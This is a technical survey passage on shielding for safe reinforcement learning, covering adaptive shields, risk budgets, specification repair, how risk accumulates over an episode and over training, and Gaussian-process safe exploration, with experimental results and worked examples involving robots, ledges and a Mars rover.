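The designer supplies the transition graph, the unsafe states and the reward. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Set the count of every transition to zero.
2. At the start of the first episode, and every u episodes after that, estimate the model from the counts and compute a new shield from it.
3. At each step, with a probability of 5%, pick a random action from the full list, whether or not the shield allows it. Otherwise, take the allowed action with the highest estimated reward.
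4. Add 1 to the count of the transition that occurred, and update the reward estimate for the action.
5. When the episode ends, put the agent back in its initial state and return to step 2.

The reward estimates come from Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one value for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the relevant value a tenth of the way towards a new estimate based on the latest reward and the next state. By default, u is 1,000, and the shield is robust and computed from linearly updating intervals, with an allowed risk of 5% over the next 100 steps.

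In a state where no action meets the 5% limit, the shield allows every action whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's. If three actions have probabilities of 70%, 69.5% and 60%, the agent may take either of the first two.

This fallback matters most at the beginning, when the lack of data makes almost every action in most of the test environments look unsafe. The first shield therefore relies mainly on the fallback and probably blocks very little, as with the two unfamiliar paths.

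### Five simulated environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations of the loop and repeated each run 100 times. They used five environments:

- **Aircraft** (1,665 states): the agent keeps its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- **Antlion** (400 states): an ant walks around a predator to a goal, and is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets.
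- **Sinkholes** (400 states): the agent chooses among several goals with different rewards and has to avoid holes on the way.
- **Crossroads** (202 states): the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One is safe, and the other pays more but can end in an accident.
- **Gravity** (2,000 states): the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early through one of two exits.

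In most of these environments, the agent had about as many accidents during training as an agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities, even though its own shield started with no probabilities. An agent without a shield generally had more accidents, especially in crossroads and gravity.

The first update caused a drop in reward in antlion, sinkholes and gravity. Until then the agent had learned under the fallback, which was usually very different from the new shield, the first based on data. Brorholt and colleagues write that the agent "effectively experiences a different environment". The new shield forbade some of the actions the agent relied on, and its table of values was out of date. Q-learning moves each value a tenth of the way toward its target per visit, so removing 90% of an error takes 22 visits. Values for earlier states take longer to correct because they depend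 on the values of later states. The reward recovered as the policy adapted.

The first update also improved the model most, as measured by the average difference between the estimated and true probabilities over all states and actions. Later updates barely changed this average, because the agent kept refining its estimates along the routes it used and learned little about the rest. Brorholt and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, since a perfect model would require visits to dangerous places that the final policy never needs.

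After one or two updates, most shields used the normal 5% test most of the time. The exceptions were the shields in the aircraft environment, where the other plane's random movements take more data to learn, and some robust shields based on Hoeffding intervals. In aircraft, the shield kept relying mostly on the fallback, which has no fixed limit on risk. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes with the robust default, which kept the agent on its imperfect early route.

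Random actions outside the shield were useful. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments, that route was good enough that the restriction didn't significantly affect the reward. In antlion and gravity, the restriction kept the agent from finding better routes.

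### How often to update

Brorholt and colleagues also varied u. Each cell below gives the final policy's average reward, then the share of its episodes that were unsafe.

| Environment | u = 250 | u = 500 | u = 1,000 | u = 1,500 | u = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
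| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

In gravity, the agent had no accidents with frequent updates (u = 250), but its reward was negative, perhaps because it often headed for an exit without collecting much. Frequent updates made both reward and safety worse in antlion, but greatly increased the reward in sinkholes. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single value of u is preferable across the environments.

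The table is hard to interpret because the experiment changes two things at once. At u = 250, the first shield based on data arrives after 250 episodes instead of 1,000, and later shields arrive four times as often. The early start may well cause most of the harm in antlion and gravity, because the agent has seen little of the environment when the shield first confines it to what it has seen. A schedule with a late first update and frequent later ones would separate the two effects, but the table doesn't include one.

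Another reason not to update too often is that estimating the model and computing the shield take more computation than anything else in the loop. Over 10,000 episodes, raising u from 250 to 2,000 reduces the number of shield computations from 40 to five.

### How far to look ahead

The lookahead h has a clearer effect than u. In crossroads, the agent took the dangerous road whenever the lookahead was 75 steps or fewer, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the length of the road, it took the safe road and had no accidents, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

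If the accidents were spread evenly along the road, a 12-step lookahead would have given a risk of about 6%, which is above the limit, so most of them must happen near the end. Once the agent has chosen the road, it has no more choices to make, so detecting the danger halfway along is too late. More data can't fix this, because the risk over the first 75 steps would be low even with the true probabilities.

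In gravity, the share of unsafe episodes fell gradually, from 47.1% with a lookahead of 6 steps to 13.2% with 50, 4.0% with 100 and 1.5% with 200. Over the same range, the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. A longer lookahead makes the same 5% limit stricter because the limit has to cover more steps. In aircraft, where episodes end after 20 steps, looking more than 25 steps ahead made no difference.

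If episodes have a natural end, a lookahead that reaches it is a sensible default. If the designer extends the lookahead but keeps the 5% limit, the shield will probably block more actions, which doesn't by itself indicate a problem with the estimates.

### Schedules and triggers

A schedule is simple, and other adaptive methods use one too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey divide policy learning into phases with safety updates and use an adaptive shield to stop the agent from repeating unsafe explorations. Brorholt and colleagues also suggest varying the threshold over time. Training could begin with an optimistic shield that encourages exploration, and the required level of safety could then rise gradually.

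With a fixed schedule, the robot waits equally long for the shield to reflect evidence that an action is safe or dangerous, but the two delays have different consequences. Suppose the shield has wrongly allowed a shortcut with a 40% risk of a fall, and the robot takes it once per episode. At u = 1,000, the robot can fall about 400 times before the next update. If the shield has wrongly blocked a safe shortcut, the robot misses 1,000 episodes' worth of extra reward, but the delay causes no falls.

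It therefore makes sense to unblock actions on a schedule and to check after every accident whether to block one. Suppose a shield based on 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals has allowed the shortcut after 104 crossings without a fall. A single fall in the next 41 crossings would raise the upper bound above 5% again, and the check would close the shortcut. The extra checks don't use up any of the permitted error probability because they can only block actions. They can't let a dangerous action through unless they leave a state with no acceptable action and trigger the fallback.

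A designer could also set a trigger for good news, recomputing the shield whenever the number of tries for some action has doubled. The intervals shrink roughly with the square root of that number, so they narrow by at most about 30% between updates, and the robot loses little by waiting. Each action triggers only about 20 updates in its first million tries. In an environment with thousands of actions, the designer would process the changes in batches.

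### A system that never stops

The loop can conveniently replace the shield between training episodes, when the agent is back at the start, but a traffic light has no such break. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) attaches a shield to the lights at a single junction in a city, where it can overrule a citywide controller's commands.

The model's state is the number of cars waiting on each of the four roads, plus the controller's current command. The model's structure is known, and its probabilities come from counts with a Dirichlet prior that treats all changes as equally likely at first. The same generic shield can therefore be installed at any junction and adapt to the local traffic.

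Queues have no maximum length, so the full model has infinitely many states. Pranger and colleagues therefore cap each queue in the model they use to compute the shield. With a cap of ten, "ten" means ten cars or more. A monitor records the traffic continuously. Every t time units, the system builds a new model, with higher caps if longer queues have occurred, and replaces the shield. In their case study, an accident on a highway sends traffic onto smaller roads. According to the paper, the adaptive shield kept the traffic moving, but without the shield, the controller allowed a jam.

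Their shield minimises a weighted average of two costs, one for poor traffic flow and one for overruling the controller, instead of enforcing an allowed risk. A bad estimate leads to longer queues rather than an accident, so the system can act on average probabilities and correct them later. It also never has to forbid an action while it waits for enough data, which makes adaptation much easier than at the robot's junction.

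### When the transition graph is wrong

Brorholt and colleagues' loop updates probabilities but never the graph, so further counting cannot add a transition that is missing from it.

One remedy is to learn the graph too. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) use automata learning to infer an MDP's states, transitions and probabilities from recorded runs. They alternate between learning the MDP and computing a shield from it. This suits environments whose structure is partly unknown, but the early shields can only cover dangers that have appeared in the runs so far.

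Another remedy is to write down the shield's assumptions and repair them when observations contradict them. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this with GR(1), a restricted temporal logic. A GR(1) specification requires certain guarantees to hold as long as the environment meets certain assumptions. Because of this restriction, the time to compute a shield grows polynomially with the size of the specification, rather than doubly exponentially as it does for full temporal logic.

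One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must be off after methane appears, because it could cause an explosion. The engineers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no correct action to offer. At that moment, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

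1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. In the mine, it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
2. A second program checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If it can, the program computes a new shield.
3. If not, the second program produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees, and repeats the process if necessary. The pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

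Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then tested them where it didn't. Every test episode met the repaired rules with the adaptive shield, but none did with a fixed shield that let the agent's choice through whenever the rules conflicted. The rewards were similar, at −765 with the adaptive shield and −747 with the fixed one. A ready-made controller computed from the repaired rules also complied every time, but its reward was only −1,018. A learning agent behind a repaired shield can therefore comply with the rules and earn a considerably higher reward than the ready-made controller.

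The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. In training, the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it used two per step once it was down to 48 units. It never ran out with the adaptive shield, or with a shield that allowed for the faster loss from the start. A fixed shield failed in every episode.

When the change came, the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface. From the greatest depth, it needs 23 steps to reach the surface, which takes 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate, and it had 48. Georgescu and colleagues chose this level so that the repair would not have to weaken any guarantee. If the change had come when the submarine was deep and had 30 units left, the repaired specification would have been consistent, but the submarine would have run out of oxygen.

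The paper describes the repair as needing no human intervention, but someone still has to decide that an explosion in the mine is worse than a flood, because the logic allows either rule to be weakened. Engineers should make such decisions before deployment, while there is time to think.

Some assumptions can be false without ever setting off the trigger. The guarantee that high water in the mine always goes down eventually depends on the assumption that methane repeatedly clears for two steps in a row. However long the methane has lasted, it might still clear on the next step, so no observation can refute the assumption. The checker can only warn the engineers that the wait has become suspiciously long.

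### Recomputing only part of the shield

New data about one action often affect only a small part of the shield. Suppose every move from the slippery tile beside the lava had a worst-case 10% chance of ending in the lava, and new data reduce this to 4%. The tile's best probability of staying safe rises from 0.90 to 0.96, and the shield can now allow the step onto it. If the agent could already move from the neighbouring tile to somewhere completely safe, the neighbouring tile's best probability stays at 1. Nothing further back changes, so the computation can stop there. If the slippery tile is the only way out of a long corridor, the computation has to continue back through the whole corridor.

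Local recomputation gives the same shield as full recomputation if it propagates every change backward until the values stop changing or it reaches the lookahead limit. It saves the most computation when the agent has learned about only a few actions in a large model. After the first update of a new shield, when almost every estimate has changed, a full computation is simpler.

Engineers can also do part of the work in advance. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that has a model of its own motion but detects obstacles only when they come within sensor range. Covering every combination of 20 possible obstacles would take over a million shields. The method instead prepares 20 shields, one for each obstacle, and combines the relevant ones while the robot is moving.

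The algorithm combines the individual shields by first keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This may leave some states with no allowed action. For instance, when a robot is between two obstacles, one shield may allow it only to steer left and the other only to steer right. The algorithm removes such states, blocks every action that could lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has an allowed action.

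In Corsi and colleagues' experiments, the preparation took a few minutes and each adaptation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing the shield from scratch took up to five times as long. No robot hit anything, which they call unsurprising because the shields are correct by construction.

The method adapts to changes in what the robot must avoid, but it doesn't help if the robot's own movements differ from the model. It also requires the allowed risk to be zero. If each of two shields allows a 5% risk from its own obstacle, an action that both allow could carry a 10% risk in total. The total could be even higher, because each shield's risk is calculated as if the robot will afterwards do whatever is safest with regard to that one obstacle.

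When the dynamics can change, the designer can similarly prepare a shield that takes the unknown quantities as inputs. Feng and colleagues use symbolic proofs to do this for bounds on a train's brakes. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) use a learned encoder to summarise recent transitions in a few numbers that reflect hidden properties such as friction or gravity, and the shield adapts to those numbers. Both approaches require the designer to know in advance what kind of thing can vary.

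### When the new shield rejects the current state

Suppose the robot is halfway along a ledge when an update puts the risk of going on at 8% and the risk of turning back at 12%, both above the 5% limit. Könighofer and colleagues note that, formally, no shield exists when no action is safe, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

Brorholt and colleagues' fallback does this automatically and would make the robot go on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) avoids a fixed limit. Its shield blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a threshold compared with the safest action available, and the designer can change this threshold while the system is running. The robot on the ledge could go in either direction with a threshold of 5 percentage points, but would have to go on with a threshold of 1 point. At least one action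 always passes, but a relative rule doesn't limit the total risk. It would still let the robot move if the two directions had risks of 90% and 91%. An engineer should therefore log every use of a fallback and investigate if its use becomes routine, as it did in the aircraft environment.

Corsi and colleagues use a shield that treats everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as unsafe, so it guarantees that the robot can stay within the visible area forever. When the robot sees more, the system computes a new shield, but it keeps using the old one until the new one covers the robot's current state. They prove that the robot stays safe and always has an allowed action, provided that the obstacles don't move.

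Keeping the old shield works because nothing the robot discovers can be worse than what that shield assumed. A shield based on estimated probabilities has this property only if each new interval lies within the previous one. With a confidence sequence, the designer can ensure this by using the overlap of all the intervals so far. An action that has passed the test then keeps passing it, as with the bounds on the train's brakes.

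The disadvantage of using the overlap is that the shield reacts slowly if the environment changes. Suppose a confidence sequence with a uniform prior certifies the shortcut after 193 crossings without a fall, and then ice raises the risk of a fall to 40%. If the shield uses the latest interval, the first fall pushes the upper bound back above 5% and closes the shortcut. If it uses the overlap, the shortcut stays open until the new interval no longer overlaps with the old ones, which takes about 30 falls. The latest interval is the better choice when conditions might change and the robot has a safe place to wait. The overlap suits a system such as a train at speed, where the physics is stable and suddenly losing all permitted actions would be dangerous.

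When the intervals stop overlapping, either a rare statistical error has occurred or the environment has changed. Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues point out in *Fear Field* that a shield can't guarantee safety after a significant change in the dynamics until its model is up to date. The old counts then describe an environment that no longer exists, so neither the old shield nor one recomputed from all the data is reliable. The system should hand control to a backup policy that doesn't depend on the outdated estimates, and start counting again.

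## Accounting for risk over the whole training run

A shield computed from good data can still let the agent fail far more often than its threshold suggests, because the threshold usually applies to one decision at a time. Operators who ask for "a risk of at most 5%" could mean any of four things:

1. Risk per decision is the chance that one action leads to a violation if the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards. The shields of Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues put their limit here.
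2. Risk per episode is the chance that a run contains a violation anywhere between its start and its end.
3. Risk over training is the chance of at least one violation in all episodes together. Operators may prefer to limit the expected number of violations.
4. Model risk is the chance that the learned intervals don't contain the true probabilities. If they don't, the shield's limit may not hold.

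### Twenty acceptable risks in a row

Suppose the robot's route has 20 ledges. The robot can cross each ledge, with a 4% risk of a fall, or walk around it safely. At the first ledge, the shield gives the crossing a safety score of 0.96, because the robot could walk around all the others. The shield allows the crossing because its limit is a 5% risk. The same test gives the same result at every later ledge. A robot that crosses all 20 ledges stays upright with probability 0.96²⁰, or 44%, so it falls in 56% of episodes. Even two crossings carry a 7.8% risk, which is above the 5% limit.

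The shield evaluates each ledge as if the robot will be careful from then on, but the robot is never careful. A longer lookahead wouldn't fix this, and neither would better estimates, since the probabilities in this example are already exact.

Brorholt and colleagues deliberately leave past risk out of their shield to keep the computation tractable. A designer could instead lower the limit per decision to 0.25%, which would keep the risk of 20 decisions below 5%. But this would forbid even a single crossing, which is well within the operators' limit. A shield can allow one crossing and forbid a second only if it keeps a record of the first.

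Heck and colleagues measured how far the risk under a shield without memory can be from the intended limit. They assumed a fully known MDP, so estimation errors did not affect the results. One of the shields they tested compares each action with the safest one available, much like the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They ran it with four models, three agents and three limits on the risk per episode, and the risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In a power-management task, the shield blocked none of a reward-seeking agent's actions, and the agent's risk of a violation was 47.9% even when the limit was 1%. In many other cases, the same shield was as strict as one with an allowed risk of zero.

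### Why memory is not enough

A shield that remembers the past still lacks information it needs, because the risk per episode also depends on what the robot would do in situations it didn't happen to reach. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe exit and a faster exit with a 10% risk of a fall, and the operators tolerate a 5% risk per episode. A robot that uses the fast exit in only one of the rooms meets the limit, because it is in that room half the time. A robot that uses it in both has a 10% risk.

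When a robot in the left room heads for the fast exit, the shield cannot observe what the robot would have done in the right room. If the shield allows the fast exit in both rooms, the risk can reach 10%. If it blocks the fast exit in one room, it interferes with a robot that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both enforce the limit and allow every safe policy. A shield can do both when the allowed risk is zero.

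One of their own shields keeps a running total of extra risk. For each choice, it takes the extra risk compared with the safest choice, multiplies it by the probability of reaching that point, and adds the result to the total. On the ledges, the first crossing adds 4% and the second would add 3.84%, so the shield blocks the second. But in the rooms, the fast exit adds 0.5 × 10% = 5% whichever room the robot is in, so the shield allows it in both. If there were 20 rooms, each reached with a probability of 5%, the shield would in every room allow a choice that is certain to cause a fall.

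The opposite approach is to assume that the agent takes the worst possible actions in the rooms it didn't enter. This guarantees that the limit is met, but in the experiments it allowed only the actions that a zero-risk shield would allow.

A third shield keeps a list of approved choices, which is empty at first. After each episode, it adds a choice the agent proposed only if the riskiest policy permitted by the longer list would meet the limit. In the two rooms, it approves whichever fast exit the robot tries first and permanently blocks the other. The safe policies it allows therefore depend on the order in which the agent tries choices. In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit, this shield allowed 54% of a reward-seeking agent's choices, and the agent's risk was 16%. The zero-risk shield allowed 21% of choices.

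Heck and colleagues also prove that updating this list in the middle of an episode would be a mistake. The shield would then approve the left exit whenever the robot was in the left room and the right exit whenever it was in the right room. Each updated shield would be safe on its own, but the robot's risk, measured before the coin toss, would be 10%. Designers who want a guarantee per episode should therefore be wary of replacing the shield during an episode.

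### A budget that travels with the agent

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* solves the problem of the two rooms by making the agent commit itself in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a violation budget, which records how much probability of a violation it may still use up. At the start of an episode, the budget equals the allowed risk. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield accepts the action if

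largest possible sum over all s′ of T(s, a, s′) × budget(s′) ≤ current budget

The sum is largest under the worst probabilities that the intervals permit. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1 because the violation is certain there. Every other state must have a budget at least equal to the worst-case risk that the agent cannot avoid from that state.

Suppose the robot arrives at the first ledge with a budget of 5%, and the worst-case risk of crossing is 4%. If v is the budget for the far side, the rule requires

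0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × v ≤ 0.05

so v is at most 1.04%. A second crossing would need at least 4%, and the shield forbids it. The robot can still use up the remainder by crossing at random, because the rule applies to the average over its random choices. If it crosses the second ledge with a probability of 26% and walks around all the others, its total risk is exactly 5%.

In the two-room example, the robot can assign a budget of 10% to the left room and zero to the right, since these average 5%. It may then use the fast exit on the left but not on the right. It could also choose the reverse, or 5% for each. The shield no longer needs an assumption about what the robot would have done in the other room, so it can allow any safe plan without allowing all of them at once.

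Wider intervals use up the risk budget faster. If the robot knows only that the chance of entering the left room is between 40% and 60%, it can assign a risk of at most 0.05 / 0.6 = 8.3% to that room. It can then take the fast exit only 83% of the times it enters that room.

The idea builds on *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025). The agent in that paper carries a similar "safety level", but its shield requires the true probabilities.

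### What the theorems guarantee

By the soundness theorem, if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk per episode within the limit. The expected budget never rises from one step to the next, and a violation sets the budget to 1. The probability of a violation so far therefore can't exceed the expected budget, which is at most the 5% the agent started with. This holds after any number of steps, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a horizon. An agent that has obeyed the rule so far can always continue to obey it.

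The shield exists only if the agent can meet the limit from the initial state even in the worst case. If every step carries a small unavoidable risk, the designer still has to end episodes after a fixed time so that the agent can meet the limit.

A second theorem bounds how much less reward the best policy under the shield can get than the best policy that is safe in the true MDP. The gap shrinks towards zero as the intervals narrow, provided that the shield is computed precisely and some policy is safer than the limit requires. The theorem also requires that any information lost by simplifying the state for the shield can be recovered from the history of the run.

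The bound is loose for realistic amounts of data. Suppose the safest policy has no risk, the limit is 5%, the discount factor (the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's) is 0.9, and the outcome probabilities learned for each action differ from the true ones by at most 0.1 percentage points in total. Even ignoring the formula's other terms, the bound allows the shield to reduce the agent's reward by 40% of the range between the worst and best possible rewards. The theorem shows that this loss eventually disappears, but the experiments give a better idea of how large it is before then.

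### The experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the budget shield in two variants each of three environments:

- **Media streaming:** the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty, but may use the fast download rate only so often. In the other variant, fast downloads tend to raise a danger level.
- **Colour bomb gridworld:** the agent walks to coloured goals on a slippery 15 × 15 grid without stepping on bombs. In the other variant, it may step on a bomb if it gets to a medic within ten steps and stays for two.
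- **Pacman:** the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost. In the other variant, its moves sometimes go wrong. The coins alone have up to 2²⁸ configurations, but they don't affect safety, so the shield ignores them and needs only 4,624 states.

They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state-action pair and computed intervals with 95% confidence for the whole model. They then compared the robust shields, both with and without a known transition graph, to a shield based on observed frequencies and one based on the true probabilities.

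The robust shields met the safety limit wherever they could be computed, but shields based on observed frequencies often did not. With few samples, agents using robust shields earned low rewards and were much safer than necessary, but with more samples their rewards came close to those earned with the true model. In slippery Pacman, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no robust shield existed, even though the allowed risk was 50%.

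The measurements by themselves are weak evidence of safety. The allowed risk was 50% in four of the six variants, 5% in ordinary Pacman and 1% in the variant with medics. The researchers measured safety over 15 episodes and averaged the results over three training runs. If a shield with a 1% limit had a risk of 5%, it would still have a 10% chance of completing all 45 episodes without a violation. The safety claim therefore rests mainly on the theorem, and the experiments are more informative about reward.

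All the samples came from a simulator before the agent started learning. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the grid's 225 states and five actions would take 22.5 million samples, including many steps onto bombs. The researchers also had to be able to start the simulator in any state. The budget controls what the agent does once the model has been learned, after the dangerous steps needed to learn it have been taken in the simulator.

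### From one episode to the whole of training

The risk budget resets every episode. If the agent uses all of a 5% budget each time, the operators should expect 500 violations in 10,000 episodes, even though the shield is working as specified.

To keep the chance of any fall in 10,000 episodes below 5%, the operators would have to limit the average risk per episode to about 5 in a million. Certifying the shortcut at that level with a 99% Clopper-Pearson interval would take more than a million crossings without a fall. Most learning agents cannot guarantee a risk this low unless they take only actions that cannot fail according to the transition graph.

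Limiting the expected number of violations is more practical. If the operators can tolerate 50 falls, they could allow a 0.5% risk in each of the 10,000 episodes. Or they could allow a 5% risk in 1,000 episodes of exploration and keep the robot on the detour in the others. The second plan makes more sense if the robot needs to take risks mainly to collect data, because it gets the data early and can use them in later episodes. The operators can also stop the exploration after a set number of falls.

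The total risk must also include random actions that bypass the shield. These can add as much as 2.5% at each junction, so two junctions can use up nearly the whole 5% budget. Brorholt and colleagues don't keep such a total, so their 5% threshold doesn't cover the agent's random actions.

Model risk behaves differently from the other three. If the operators have 95% confidence in the intervals and a 5% limit per episode, they could combine these into an upper bound of 9.75% per episode, but this bound doesn't show how falls may accumulate over a whole run. The falls that the limit permits are spread over the episodes and will usually number close to 500 in 10,000. If the intervals are wrong, they stay wrong in every episode until somebody corrects them, and until then the theorem sets no limit on the number of falls. The 95% confidence also has to remain valid as the operators recompute the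 shield during training, which requires confidence sequences or an error schedule.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a similar budget without a model. The agent learns to estimate the future cost of each action directly, and the bound on expected cost during training depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### What to log

Brorholt and colleagues track violations, use of the fallback, and the average error of the learned model. Outside a simulator, nobody can compute that error because it requires the true probabilities. Interval widths, listed by action, are the best substitute.

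| What to log | What a failure looks like | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per 1,000 episodes, with the risky actions that preceded each one | 70 or more at a 5% limit per episode. If the limit held, this would happen less than 1% of the time. | Several allowed risks in one episode point to a shield without memory. Repeated falls after the same action point to a wrong model. |
| Fallback use, as a share of all decisions | The share stays high after several updates, so the stated limit rarely applies. | Whether the intervals are too wide, or the environment has no action that meets the limit. |
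| Blocked actions, with their counts and both ends of their intervals | An action stays blocked, its count stays the same, and the lower end of its interval is below the limit. The shield is blocking it for lack of data. | Whether a similar action, a simulator or a supervised trial could supply the data. |
| Interval widths for the actions the agent uses, with recent frequencies | An interval is narrow, but recent outcomes fall well outside it. | Whether the environment has changed. Old counts may have to go. |
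| Unused budget at the end of each episode, if the shield has one | Almost all of it is left every time, and rewards are low. | Whether wide intervals are making every useful action look too expensive. |

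## Expanding a safe region with Gaussian processes

An interval MDP usually has a separate interval for every transition, so crossing one ledge many times doesn't narrow the interval for the next one. This wastes information on open ground, where neighbouring patches tend to be about equally steep. A Gaussian process uses that similarity to predict the steepness of places the agent has never visited, with margins of error.

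### Predicting a point from its neighbours

Suppose a rover drives along a line of cells. Each cell has a safety margin, which is negative if the cell is unsafe, and the rover can measure the margin of the cell it is in. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over the functions that could describe these margins. The designer specifies it with a mean, here zero everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the margins at x and x′. A common kernel is

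k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

The length scale ℓ determines how far a measurement carries. After the rover measures a margin y at x₁, the prediction for cell x is

mean = k(x, x₁) × y / (1 + noise variance)

variance = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + noise variance)

With more measurements, matrices of kernel values replace the single numbers.

Suppose ℓ is 2 cells, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rover measures a margin of 1. The prediction for the next cell is 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Four cells away, the prediction is 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the measurement gives almost no information about that cell.

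### From a prediction to a guarantee

These standard deviations are right on average over terrains drawn from the prior, but the rover is on one particular terrain. A safety guarantee needs a multiplier β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true margin − predicted mean| ≤ β × standard deviation

holds for every cell and after every measurement. Like a confidence sequence, this bound stays valid however the rover chooses its next measurement.

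Chowdhury and Gopalan proved the version that most methods now use. For normally distributed noise of known variance, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a form that for a single unknown function reads

β = B + √( 2 × (γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

Here γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided about any function, and it grows slowly for smooth kernels. B is an upper limit on the true function's norm, which measures how sharply the function varies relative to the kernel. With ℓ = 2, the smoothest function with a margin of 1 in two neighbouring cells has a norm of about 1.03. A function that drops from 1 to −1 between those cells has a norm of at least 4.1, so a designer who sets B to 2 assumes that the terrain has no such drop.

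The bound is therefore guaranteed only if the kernel can represent the true function, B is large enough, and the designer knows how noisy the measurements are. With B = 2, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is about 7.6.

### Certifying one cell from another

The SafeOpt algorithm (Sui and colleagues, 2015) uses bounds of this kind to find the best setting of a machine without trying an unsafe one. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) mentions applications to robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. SafeOpt can jump from one setting to any other, whereas a rover has to drive to each new place and be able to leave it again.

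In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause add these requirements. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that every action has a single result, which the agent knows in advance. Only the safety margins are unknown. The designer supplies a safe seed, a kernel and a slope limit, the most that the margin can change from one cell to the next. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

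1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the margin of every state, and keep the overlap with all earlier bounds.
2. Certify a state if some state in the current safe set has a lower bound of at least the slope limit times the distance between the two.
3. Add a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one step from that set and can return through certified states.
4. List the safe states that could expand the certified set. These are the states where a measurement as high as the upper bound would certify something new.
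5. Go to the listed state with the widest interval by the shortest safe path, and measure its margin.

The algorithm stops when no listed state has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

Suppose the slope limit is 0.3 per cell and the rover has certified a margin of 0.8 where it stands. The next cell then has a margin of at least 0.5, and the one after it at least 0.2. The third could be as low as −0.1, so the rover can certify only two more cells from this measurement. If the certified margin were 0.2, it couldn't certify any more, because the next cell could be as low as −0.1.

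This can permanently keep the rover out of safe cells. Suppose the true margins along the line are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Every cell is safe, and the margin never changes by more than 0.2 per cell. The rover starts in the first cell and reaches the fourth, where the margin is 0.2. It cannot certify the fifth cell from there, and the earlier cells are too far away to certify it either. More measurements won't change this, because the margins on the rover's side of the dip are already known. The rover needs a smaller slope limit or another safe seed on the far side.

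The paper's main theorem gives two guarantees that jointly hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The rover never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has certified every state that any method could certify from the seed with the same slope limit and measurements accurate to ε. In the example, exploration counts as complete when the rover reaches the fourth cell. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of the safe region, and halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

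### A rover on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data from Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. They set the safety threshold at a slope of 25°, although the simulated rover can climb slopes of up to 30°. The Gaussian process models the height of the ground, with a length scale of 14.5 metres. Safety depends on the height difference between neighbouring squares, so the rover may be allowed to drive down a slope that it is not allowed to drive up.

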